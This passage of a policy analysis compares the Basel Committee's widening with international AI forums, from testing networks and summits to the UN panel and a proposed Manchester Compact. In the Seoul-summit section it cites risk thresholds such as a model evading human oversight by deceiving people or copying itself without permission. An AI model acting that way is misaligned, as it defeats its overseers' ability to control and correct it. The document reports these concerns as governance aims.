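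The entrants are a less likely, though possible, cause of the stricter rules. Their known interventions in the Committee mostly opposed strictness. India argued against the higher ratios, and emerging members resisted tougher rules on trade finance and government bonds. The entrants had protested about banks' own models in 2001 and 2002, so they might have been expected to challenge the models if they had been a strong force for strictness. The 2010 text left the models largely alone, and Walter found no sign that the emerging members brought about the later limits.

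The new members may have made a difference in other ways. The leaders of China, India and Brazil were at the G20 summits that demanded the new rules. Their countries' presence on the Committee could also have helped even if their officials said nothing, since a strict rule is easier to accept when competitors have to follow it too. Lall notes in *Timing as a source of regulatory influence* that extending membership to the G20 countries, together with commitments from more than 100 governments to adopt Basel III, meant banks could not credibly threaten to move abroad. But more than 100 countries had already adopted the earlier accord, so the widening can have added only a little to this effect.

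The crisis and the entrants may also each explain less than one would conclude from the headline ratios. The Committee had started on parts of Basel III before the crisis, and Lall thinks the result fell well short of what was needed. But the bank in the example had to raise its common equity from 6 to at least 21, even with no change to its models. It is hard to imagine regulators agreeing to that in 2006.

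The crisis therefore seems the best explanation of the three, especially for the first part of Basel III. It explains the 2017 agreement less well, because the members agreed to limit the use of models nine years after Lehman Brothers failed, when the public was much less angry. That agreement came after long delays and set a lower floor than some members had wanted, which suggests that urgency affects how much the members can agree on but is not the only reason they agree.

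Several kinds of evidence could separate these explanations better:

- Researchers could extend the study of leaked positions to the 2009 entrants. The letters from Chinese, Indian and Brazilian banks are public, and many of their regulators' speeches are too. If the entrants mattered, final texts should have moved towards their positions on questions that divided the incumbents.
- The drafts that working groups exchanged before publication would show who weakened a proposal before the public saw it. This would answer Koetter's objection and test Lall's claim about early access.
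- A comparison of rules that the same 28 members wrote in calm years and in anxious ones would show how much depends on the crisis, since the membership would be constant.

All three would still miss the rules that nobody proposed. James and Quaglia (2023), in *Why are international standards not set?*, point out that most research explains the standards countries agreed on, although weak or missing ones are common. If a member kept a subject off the agenda, there would be no draft to compare with a final text, and the data would not distinguish that member from one that had never objected to anything.

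## Whether countries carried out the rules, and whether the rules suited them

Even a strict rule protects depositors only if countries put it into effect. A country can copy a Basel standard into its law while its supervisors let weak banks ignore it. It can also enforce the standard faithfully and gain little, because the Basel Committee wrote it with a different kind of bank in mind. Whether countries adopted the rules, whether they applied them, and whether the rules suited their banking systems are therefore separate questions.

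Nearly all the emerging economies that joined in 2009 got the top grade for their written capital rules, while the EU got the second-lowest. It is much harder to establish whether the new members' supervisors and banks followed those rules. The question of whether the rules were suitable is most serious for poorer countries with no seat, many of which adopted standards meant for much larger banks.

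### How members grade one another

The Basel Committee set up its peer reviews, the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, in 2012. Members report when they adopt each standard, and teams drawn mostly from other members' authorities check whether the national rules match the agreed text. The Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the procedure.

A review takes about a year. The country assesses itself first. Two assessors then compare each part of its rules with the Basel text and list the places where the rules fall short. To measure how much a shortfall matters, the team collects data from banks that normally hold at least 60% of the relevant assets. Suppose a bank reports capital of 30 against risk-weighted assets of 300, a ratio of 10%, but the national rules give some loans a lower weight than Basel does. If the Basel weights would produce 320, the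 ratio should be 9.4%, so the national rules overstate it by about 0.6 percentage points.

The country can amend its rules until a cut-off date, usually ten to twelve weeks before publication, and gaps it closes by then do not count against it. The team then chooses one of four grades. "Compliant" means that the remaining gaps have no effect on financial stability or on fair competition between banks in different countries. "Largely compliant" means that they have a limited effect, and "partially non-compliant" a significant one. "Non-compliant" means that the effect is severe or that the country has not adopted the standard. The third grade was called "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, when the Basel Committee (2025) renamed it to make the order of the grades clearer.

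The table gives the grades for the United States, the EU and the ten emerging economies on the Committee, from the Basel Committee's *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020). The last column, tallied from the same document, covers 19 standards whose deadlines had passed by November 2020 and counts those for which the member had not published even a draft rule.

| | Capital rules | Liquidity coverage ratio | Overdue standards with no draft |
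|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Compliant | Compliant | 1 |
| Brazil | Compliant | Compliant | 1 |
| China | Compliant | Compliant | 7 |
| India | Compliant | Largely compliant | 4 |
| Indonesia | Largely compliant | Compliant | 0 |
| Mexico | Compliant | Compliant | 8 |
| Russia | Compliant | Compliant | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | Compliant | Largely compliant | 0 |
| South Africa | Compliant | Compliant | 1 |
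| Turkey | Compliant | Compliant | 5 |
| United States | Largely compliant | Compliant | 3 |
| European Union | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant | 0 |

Later reviews followed a similar pattern. By November 2020 the Committee had graded ten members on the net stable funding ratio and the limits on lending to any one borrower. It found all ten compliant with both, and six were emerging economies. The United States was graded only "largely compliant" on both in July 2023, as riskcompliance.biz reported, and Britain received the same grades in December 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

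### Why the emerging members got better grades

Turkey's better grade does not show that it regulated its banks better than the United States did. Grades differed partly because members had until a cut-off date to correct their rules. The reviews of capital rules found more than 1,200 deviations from the Basel text, and members corrected most of them in time. A central bank that writes its own capital rules can do this in a few months, but the EU's rules are legislation, which takes much longer to change. Emerging-country officials told Walter that they, too, had most trouble when a Basel standard required a new law.

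The two large incumbents, the EU and the United States, also fell short. Twelve of the EU's 14 components were compliant or largely compliant, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, but its rules on banks' own credit-risk models were materially non-compliant. American Banker's *US mostly complying with Basel regime* reported that two American components received the same grade. One was securitisation, because the Basel text based risk weights on the opinions of credit rating agencies, which American law forbids regulators to do. Many people blamed those agencies for the crisis, so this deviation may well have been an improvement.

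The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, objected that this way of grading could give a country a poor grade for technical differences even if its banks had to hold more capital overall. It expected American regulators to hold banks to 100% of the risk-weighted assets calculated under the standard weights, where the Basel floor is 72.5%. For a bank with 500 of these assets, a 7% requirement would mean 35 of common equity, compared with 25.4 at the Basel floor.

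Under the Handbook, a stricter national rule counts as compliant but cannot make up for a gap elsewhere. Otherwise, a country could offset very low capital requirements for derivatives with high ones for mortgages. Its derivatives dealers would still have an advantage over foreign rivals, and they might be the banks most likely to fail.

Several emerging members also went beyond the Basel minimum. In June 2015 the Committee graded India "compliant" and noted that some of its capital requirements were more conservative than Basel's. According to The Philippine Star's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015), it also found several rules in Mexico and Hong Kong more conservative.

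Countries with good grades from the Basel Committee did not always adopt its standards on time. The Committee graded China's capital rules compliant in 2013, but in 2020 China still had no draft rules for seven overdue standards. The grades cover only the packages that the Committee has reviewed, and many of the missing standards came later. The EU, which had the worst grade for capital, had at least a draft for every overdue standard. Andrew Walter's count for May 2019 showed much the same pattern. Both counts weight all standards equally, though some concern derivatives that few banks in these countries trade.

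Members are still adopting the rules that the Committee finished between 2017 and 2019. According to the Basel Committee, three quarters of members had published all of them by 30 September 2026, and 47% had them fully in force. The 47% is probably nine of 19 members, counting the EU as one and leaving out Russia, which has not reported since 2021. Delays in the United States, the EU and Britain account for part of the gap. The Committee plans to grade members' versions of the new capital rules one group at a time, beginning with Hong Kong in late 2026. Mexico, South Africa and Turkey are due in 2030, more than twelve years after the 2017 agreement.

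### Compliant rules and unsound banks

The assessors compare the text of national rules with the Basel text. Under the Handbook, they are not expected to check whether banks follow a national rule that matches the Basel one, or to judge how well supervisors do their work. The IMF and the World Bank cover supervision in separate reviews.

Comparing a country's capital rule with the Basel text leaves out a lot, because the rule can match word for word while a bank holds too little capital. Suppose a bank has capital of 9 against risk-weighted assets of 100, so it meets an 8% requirement. Borrowers will never repay loans worth 5, but the supervisor lets the bank keep them on its books at full value. If the bank recorded the loss, it would have capital of 4 against assets of 95, or about 4%.

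Russia got its "compliant" grade in March 2016, during a run of bank failures and expensive state rescues that had begun in 2008. In the years after India got its good grade, bad loans grew at its state-owned banks, which make up about 70% of the banking sector. The Reserve Bank of India restricted new lending by banks with too many bad loans or too little capital. Narendra Modi's government objected that the restrictions would hurt growth, and that requirements above the Basel minimum put small firms at a disadvantage. The Reserve Bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December 2018, three weeks after a well-publicised meeting with the government.

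Walter attributes the Indian banks' troubles mostly to bad loans rather than to any departure from Basel. The Reserve Bank seems to have been applying its rules, and the government wanted it to apply them less strictly. Whether a capital rule works depends on how such disputes end, which no one can predict by comparing a country's written rules with Basel's.

Some evidence suggests that banks did change. The Committee's 2020 report found that large internationally active banks had almost doubled their common equity since 2011, and that all of them met the Basel III minimum at the end of 2019. The banks reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover the biggest banks worldwide, so they do not show what the widening contributed. The grades do not show this either, because India had adopted the first Basel accord in 1992 and Basel II from 2007, and might have adopted Basel III without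 a seat. The best evidence that membership mattered is the long list of corrections that members made during the reviews. Countries outside the Committee do not go through these reviews, so they have no deadline for fixing their mistakes.

### Why countries with no seat adopt the rules

In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions were lifted, the governor of Iran's central bank said he would move quickly to adopt the latest Basel standards. Iran had no part in writing them, but he wanted to convince foreign banks that Iranian banks were safe to deal with. Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, uses this example to introduce a four-year study of eleven countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. She asks why poorer countries with small, mostly domestic banks adopt rules intended for banks with trillions of dollars in assets.

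She finds that countries adopt the rules more because of reputation and competition than because they judge them the best available. Politicians want foreign capital, and large local banks want to expand abroad, where regulators will ask how their home country supervises them. Officials also pick up ideas from international policy circles. Copying rules also takes less work than designing them, which matters a lot in a country with few specialists.

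Other pressures discourage adoption. Politicians may fear losing control over who gets credit, small domestic banks complain about the cost, and regulators doubt that they can apply such complicated rules. The balance of these pressures differs from country to country. Some regulators in the study keep up with the Committee's work and adopt the main parts of each new standard, while others adopt only a few parts or stay with rules based on the much simpler standards of the 1980s.

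Emily Jones and Alexandra Zeitz had already described adoption in developing countries as often "shallow and highly selective" in a 2017 study that Walter cites. A 2018 survey of 100 jurisdictions by Hohl and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements also found wide variation, even for the capital and liquidity rules that countries had adopted most. Countries had made little progress on the leverage ratio or the net stable funding ratio, and they differed more under Basel III than before.

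Selective adoption may be sensible, since a country whose banks trade no derivatives loses nothing by ignoring the derivatives rules. Adopting a standard for show is more worrying, because foreign investors and the country's own depositors may then trust banks that nobody is checking.

It is not clear that adoption brings the reward these governments hope for. Duvvuri Subbarao, the former Indian central bank governor, has written that markets "shun economies which do not meet global standards". Walter finds little support for this. In the studies he cites, banks' scores on Basel measures are at best weakly linked to their credit ratings or market value. According to one of these studies, emerging countries in crisis usually gain credibility only if they also let global banks into their markets. Walter suspects that regulators sometimes invoke market pressure to persuade politicians to accept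 stricter rules. Jones's explanation holds even if the reward is not real, because a governor who believes in it will act the same way.

### Rules for simple banking systems

The fullest case that Basel III fits poorer countries badly comes from a task force of regulators and economists, several of them from countries outside the Committee. The Center for Global Development's *Making Basel III Work for Emerging Markets and Developing Economies* (2019) concludes that the Committee set the rules mainly with advanced economies in mind. It lists five ways in which most emerging and developing countries differ:

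- Foreign money arrives and leaves suddenly, and many countries can borrow abroad only in dollars or another hard currency.
- Their economies are more volatile, partly because they depend on commodity prices and their banks lend to only a few industries.
- Companies rely mostly on banks, since markets for shares and bonds are small.
- Data are scarce.
- Regulators have few staff and limited powers.

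One of these differences, a volatile economy, is a reason to require more capital, while scarce data and small staffs are reasons for rules that are easier to check. A country could require 12% capital using a short list of standard risk weights, which would be simpler and stricter than an 8% requirement that lets banks use their own models. The task force also wants regulators to consider how much the requirements would reduce lending, because extra lending brings higher economic returns in poor countries than in rich ones.

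The task force recommends proportionality, which means adapting the standards to a country's circumstances without weakening supervision. If each country does this alone, banks may move business to whichever neighbour has the lightest version, so the task force wants the regulators of each region to agree on a common one. Walter doubts that this would be easier than a global agreement, since banking systems in Asia differ more from one another than those of the G20 do. He proposes that the global bodies publish general guidance and then approve regional versions, so that investors would trust those versions.

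One reply is that the Basel rules already allow all this, because they leave many choices to national authorities and the Committee has never defined the "internationally active banks" for which it writes them. Members use this freedom. The United States can apply Basel III to a small number of its largest banks, and Russia applies the standards more fully to its larger banks. The rules on banks' own credit-risk models do not apply in Argentina or Indonesia. Countries outside the Committee have even more freedom, because they have made no commitment to follow the standards.

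But using this freedom well takes expertise that these regulators lack. Choosing which parts of a long and technical rulebook to leave out is harder than copying it. A country's own version may also look like a lower standard to foreigners, which would defeat the purpose for a government that adopted the rules to improve its reputation. A simpler version approved by the Committee would solve both problems. The reply is stronger for the Committee's own members, who have more staff and can point to their grades.

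### What the new members asked for

The countries that joined in 2009 made part of this case as members. India argued most openly that the same rules would have different effects at different stages of financial development. Officials from several emerging members wanted longer deadlines for their countries than for the advanced ones. The resistance to higher risk weights for trade finance and government bonds was also about whether the rules suited the countries resisting them.

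In these requests, countries sought better terms for themselves on particular points. Walter records no joint proposal from the emerging members for a simpler set of rules, and he found that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa had no common position on financial regulation. The broad case for proportionality came largely from outside the membership, from academics, a Washington think tank and central bankers from countries such as Uganda, Jordan and Botswana. India and China have large banks and thousands of officials, so they did not face the burden that falls on a small regulator, and India's seat did not give Uganda a representative.

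Indian banks were also less hostile to Basel III than some Indian critics were. In a 2015 survey, most financial-sector respondents agreed that it was a "necessary evil" that would be largely good for the system in the long run.

### The price of flexibility

The freedom to adapt the rules at home helped keep the emerging-economy members content. Chinese officials contrasted this freedom with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement they expected to limit their choices far more. If the committee's rules had been binding, it might have lost some of these members or never attracted them. It might also have lost the United States, which has repeatedly departed from Basel standards.

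The drawback is that the rules differ from one country to another, and the grades partly conceal this because the assessors leave national discretion out of them. For example, two banks might each hold 500 of company loans and 500 of their own government's bonds. Both regulators can be fully compliant even if one gives the bonds a risk weight of zero, as Basel allows, and the other uses 20%. To meet a 7% requirement, the first bank would need 35 of common equity and the second would need 42.

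Differences in which banks the rules cover matter even more. The EU applies the standards to almost all its banks, so a medium-sized bank in Germany has to follow rules that may not apply to a similar bank in Ohio. Some of this variation is the proportionality that the task force wanted. But Walter warns that governments may also use this freedom to please domestic interests, weakening the stability that the rules should bring. An outsider who reads only the published rules often cannot tell which has happened.

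Flexibility was useful in the 2020 pandemic, when governments wanted banks to keep lending. The Basel rules permit most of the relief that members gave, such as letting banks run down their buffers. Some members went further and temporarily left government bonds out of the leverage ratio, or acted to stop capital requirements from rising on loans to particular industries such as tourism. The Committee recorded these measures, noted that they were temporary, and asked no member to withdraw them.

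## Which AI forums exist, who sits in them, and what widening has done so far

The Basel Committee was already writing rules for banks when it admitted new members, so we can ask how the newcomers affected those rules. Few international AI forums write rules. Most produce testing methods, scientific reviews or political statements. Joining a testing group takes engineers and computers, while signing a declaration takes only a government's approval.

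The table sorts the main forums by what they produce, as of December 2026.

| Forum | What it produces | Who belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The Network | Tests of AI models and guidance on testing | Nine countries and the EU |
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific assessment | Independent experts, with advisers from about 30 countries |
| UN scientific panel | Scientific assessment | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
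| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion | All UN members |
| AI summits | Political declarations | Whoever signs (91 countries and organisations at New Delhi) |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Voluntary code for AI developers | The G7 and the EU, with a wider group of "Friends" |
| Global Partnership on AI | Policy analysis, through the OECD | 44 countries |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Planned: technical standards and help for poorer countries | 38 founding members |
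| Council of Europe AI convention | Binding treaty | Countries that ratify it |

Only the convention in the last row legally binds its members in how they govern AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Its text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no test that a frontier model has to pass. The EU's AI Act does impose legal duties on the developers of the most capable models, but it is the law of one bloc. No international forum has set a standard for frontier AI comparable to Basel's 8% capital requirement of 1988.

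### The Network

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, founded the Network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The same ten appear in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul.

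Seven of the ten members belonged to the Financial Stability Forum before it widened in 2009. None of the ten emerging economies on the Basel Committee is a member. China is not a member, although Chinese companies develop some of the world's most capable models. Neither is India, which announced its own safety institute in January 2025 and hosted the AI summit of February 2026. Kenya is the only developing country with a seat.

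The Network does not set standards the way the Basel Committee does. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, describes its members as technical organisations that want a common understanding of AI risks and how to reduce them. They planned to cooperate on research, testing, interpreting test results, and including countries "at all levels of development". Each of the four plans is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement does not oblige members to adopt anything and provides for no peer review.

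The members try to agree on how to measure what a model can do. Suppose two institutes test whether a model can break into a computer system, and the model succeeds on one attempt in ten. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 65% (1 − 0.9^10, if the attempts are independent). Both are correct, but a minister who saw both figures might think they described two different models. Shared methods can prevent this, but they do not settle how high the figure may go before a company should withhold the model, which a risk standard would have to do.

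In the first joint exercise, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Llama 3.1 405B, a model made by Meta, according to the fact sheet that NIST (2024), the US standards agency, published for the launch. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented facts when working from a given text. Small differences in method, and in how the model had been optimised, could change the results. In 2025 Singapore led a second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. A third, that July, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks involving AI agents.

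The work on languages is the clearest benefit of the Network's varied membership. By early 2026 the members had agreed that evaluations should account for different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. This was one of eight points of agreement in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Most of the others are sound practice that no government would have reason to resist, such as having a clear objective and explaining the method well enough for others to repeat the test.

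The members and the companies they met had left five questions open. One was whether evaluators should use risk models, which explain how the thing a test measures could lead to real-world harm. The others were what to test first when time and money are short, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. By July, three institutes had published their own answers. Singapore's institute addressed how to test whole systems. France's recommended starting from the decision that a test is meant to inform. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build weapons or get around a model's safeguards. None of the three addressed risk models, the question closest to a safety standard.

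The Network completed its first best-practice document the same month, 20 months after its launch. The document advises evaluators who work independently of developers on choosing tests, making results comparable, bringing out a model's full capabilities, and keeping records. The Basel Committee, with 27 members, took 12 months to get from its first Basel III proposals to an agreed text. The comparison is loose, since the Network was also running joint tests and no summit had given it a deadline, but having only ten members evidently does not guarantee speed.

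Small size has not given the members equal influence either. The July document builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to the same subject. In February, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), then the American member, observed that the emerging consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guide to automated tests. It promised to keep working for good measurement science and to "advocate for U.S. interests". Indian officials complained that the advanced economies had similarly unequal influence in Basel. The Americans may have more influence because they did more of the work, which is also how incumbents in Basel kept theirs.

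In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to changing priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep up with the technology. Britain became the Network's coordinator, taking over the leading role from the United States, its first chair. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* treats the decision as part of a series, since the British and American institutes had both removed the word from their own names earlier that year.

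The Network's work also changed. In November 2024 its members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing the risks of advanced AI. By February 2026 they were unsure whether an evaluation needed a risk model, and the official accounts presented testing largely as a way to increase public trust and encourage people to use AI. The Network had the same ten members throughout, so widening cannot have caused the change. The change of government in Washington in January 2025 is a more likely cause.

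### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI did widen. *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, examines what went wrong with it. Canada and France conceived the Partnership as an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. The United States at first stayed out, then joined as a founding member in 2020 to shape the new body and create a coalition that would isolate China. The Partnership began with 15 members, including India and Singapore, and had 29 four years later, among them Argentina, Brazil and Senegal. In July 2024 the Partnership merged with the AI policy work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that had hosted its secretariat.

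Brookings blames the Partnership's troubles on its structure, budget and mission. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, oversaw the working groups, so other members thought the founders were in control and felt little ownership of the work. Funding was uncertain because the organisers, hoping to attract members, had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. Staff kept changing. Foreign governments also found it nearly impossible to fund centres that belonged to other governments. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

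The disagreement about the mission did the most damage. The experts who joined thought they would be recommending policy. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that governments would make policy elsewhere, and that the Partnership should produce practical tools. The Partnership produced few useful policy recommendations or tools. The OECD's own experts, meanwhile, wrote a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a method of tracking incidents.

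Brookings calls the near-doubling of the membership the Partnership's "most demonstrable success", and none of the three problems came from having too many members. The founders' control and the confusion over the mission were already there when it had 15. The third problem, a shortage of money, came from relying on small voluntary contributions, which also helped widen the membership by making it easy to join. The countries that entered the FSB in 2009 accepted peer reviews and committed to implementing standards. Countries that joined the Partnership took on few obligations, which may be why so many joined.

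The commentary concludes that inclusivity should not be an organisation's only aim and that a body can become more inclusive over time. It argues that smaller groups of like-minded countries move faster and avoid gridlock and diluted recommendations. Its main example is the OECD's AI principles. Discussions in the G7 in 2016 and 2017 led to the principles, more than 40 countries adopted them in 2019, and the G20 then based its own on them. But these are broad principles on matters such as fairness and transparency, which are easy for a government to accept. We cannot tell from this example whether a demanding rule would spread as easily.

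Two months after the merger was announced, Brookings forecast that it would solve all three problems, because the OECD has regular dues, a clear mandate and an established way of consulting outside experts. The merger brought six countries from outside the OECD into its AI work, for a total of 44.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits have widened far more than any other forum on frontier AI. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Each ended with at least one political declaration, so we can compare what governments were willing to sign as the number of signatories grew.

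| Declaration | Signatories | Of China, the UK and the US, who signed | What it contains on severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All three | Recognises possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | UK and US | Plans for thresholds of severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | China | General support for safe and trustworthy AI |
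| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 by 24 February | All three | Secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes |

The signatories at Bletchley acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They agreed to study the risks together and develop risk-based policies, but accepted no limits on what a model could do.

The ministers in Seoul went further and agreed to work on thresholds, the points at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help someone outside government obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to have proposals ready for the summit in France. Sixteen companies, including one from China, also promised to set their own thresholds, and not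 to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

The Paris statement contained no thresholds. Its signatories wanted to widen access to AI, protect jobs and limit AI's energy use, and they listed safety among several qualities AI should have. The New Delhi declaration continued in this direction. Lokmat Times' *New Delhi declaration on AI Impact signatories reach 91* (2026) reports that the declaration's seven themes include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills, and secure and trusted AI. The summit also set up a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks for developers. The declaration refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles".

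The summit texts do not fit well with the idea that safety commitments weaken as more governments sign, although the signatory counts point that way. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which all joined the Basel Committee in 2009, signed at Bletchley and recognised the possibility of catastrophic harm. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed another. The thresholds were in the ministers' text, which had more signatories. China did not sign it, so we cannot tell whether China would have objected to the thresholds, or whether they would have survived its objections.

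Some of the change is due to the hosts, who choose the subject and usually write the first draft. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit, and India an AI Impact Summit. Even with the same guest list, a French or Indian draft would have had less about catastrophic risk than the British one.

American policy changed too. Weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain also refused, partly because it thought the statement did too little to address national security. China and India signed, but the two governments that had done most to put frontier risk on the agenda did not. A safety-minded incumbent can weaken a declaration by refusing to sign it as well as by demanding changes.

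The number of signatories to the New Delhi declaration may also be a result of its wording. A government can sign a list of voluntary aims without consulting its legislature or its companies. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, within three days of the declaration's adoption. If the text had required governments to inspect AI developers, these three would probably have taken longer, and some of the other 88 might not have signed.

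The number of signatories probably had some effect of its own. Most of the 91 have no company that develops frontier models, and their immediate interest is affordable access to AI. A host that wants their signatures has to address this in the text. The text can still cover the risks, as the Bletchley Declaration did, but every new subject makes it easier for a government to sign for one reason and ignore the rest.

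### The UN panel and other scientific assessments

Scientific assessment can involve many countries without giving each a veto. After the Bletchley summit, governments backed the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 countries, including China and the United States, nominated advisers for the first edition, published in January 2025. The EU, the UN and the OECD did too. The advisers commented on drafts, but the independent experts who wrote the report decided what went into it, so no government could block a finding.

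In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a panel with a broader political basis, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both are limited to non-military uses. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Because the Assembly decides by vote, the UN could appoint its panel over American objections, which the Basel Committee could not have done.

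Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It is the broadest of the forums and has the least power, since it exists for governments and others to exchange views. Brookings had advised the UN to bring existing networks together instead of building a new organisation to control them, and the Dialogue is close to what it recommended.

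### The G7 and its Friends

The G7 widened its AI work differently, by writing a code of conduct first and then inviting other governments to support it. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, and is voluntary for companies that develop advanced AI. Under the code, companies should, among other things, test their systems before and after release and publish what the systems can and cannot do. The group of supporting governments, the Friends of the Hiroshima Process, had 53 countries by September 2024, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

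The Friends gave the code a wider audience without reopening the text, which in effect made them a second tier of members. Because the code was finished before they joined, their number cannot have weakened it. Their support is also not evidence that they influenced it, just as the adoption of the 1988 accord by more than 100 countries did not show that those countries had helped to write it.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

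China has already founded its own AI organisation, whereas no rival to the Basel Committee or the FSB formed after 2009. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

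The Shanghai organisation's membership overlaps with the countries outside the Network. Brazil signed, and a photograph in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) shows its minister for public services, Esther Dweck, beside the Chinese foreign minister. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Serbia, Cuba and ten African states. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Four of the ten emerging economies on the Basel Committee (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Russia) are in the Shanghai organisation, and none of the four is in the Network.

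EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. The organisation was still preparing to operate. China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and building skills and capacity in developing countries. That would give poorer members something the Network mostly does not offer.

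Its plans also overlap with the Network's work. RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among the organisation's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. If the organisation writes standards for testing AI, a developer might one day face one set of methods from the Network and another from Shanghai. So far it has published none, so it can't yet show how good a broad body's standards would be. Signing also commits a government to little until it ratifies.

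The United States and China, the two largest AI powers, have meanwhile been talking directly. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. These talks have the narrowest possible membership and give other countries no say, but they cover military AI, which the UN panel and Dialogue leave out.

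### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain is making the most ambitious current attempt to combine breadth with substance. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered to use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He called Britain a potential "honest broker" because of its expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

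On 30 November he gave more detail. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

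Burnham's reason was the prospect of AI that could build better AI with little or no human involvement. AISI had advised him that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was not certain. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which would let them benefit from its work without joining the Network. AISI is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

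The second and third guardrails are more concrete than anything in the New Delhi declaration, because a government could check whether a developer had reported an incident or admitted outside experts. But EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) stresses that the Compact is a proposal that nobody has agreed to. Burnham wants the G20 to sign it at a summit in November 2027.

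Choosing the G20 would change who takes part. All ten emerging economies on the Basel Committee are G20 members, so China, India and Brazil would negotiate the text. Kenya and Singapore, which belong to the Network, have no G20 seats of their own, though the African Union has one. The G20 works by consensus, and its members have failed to agree on joint statements about the war in Ukraine.

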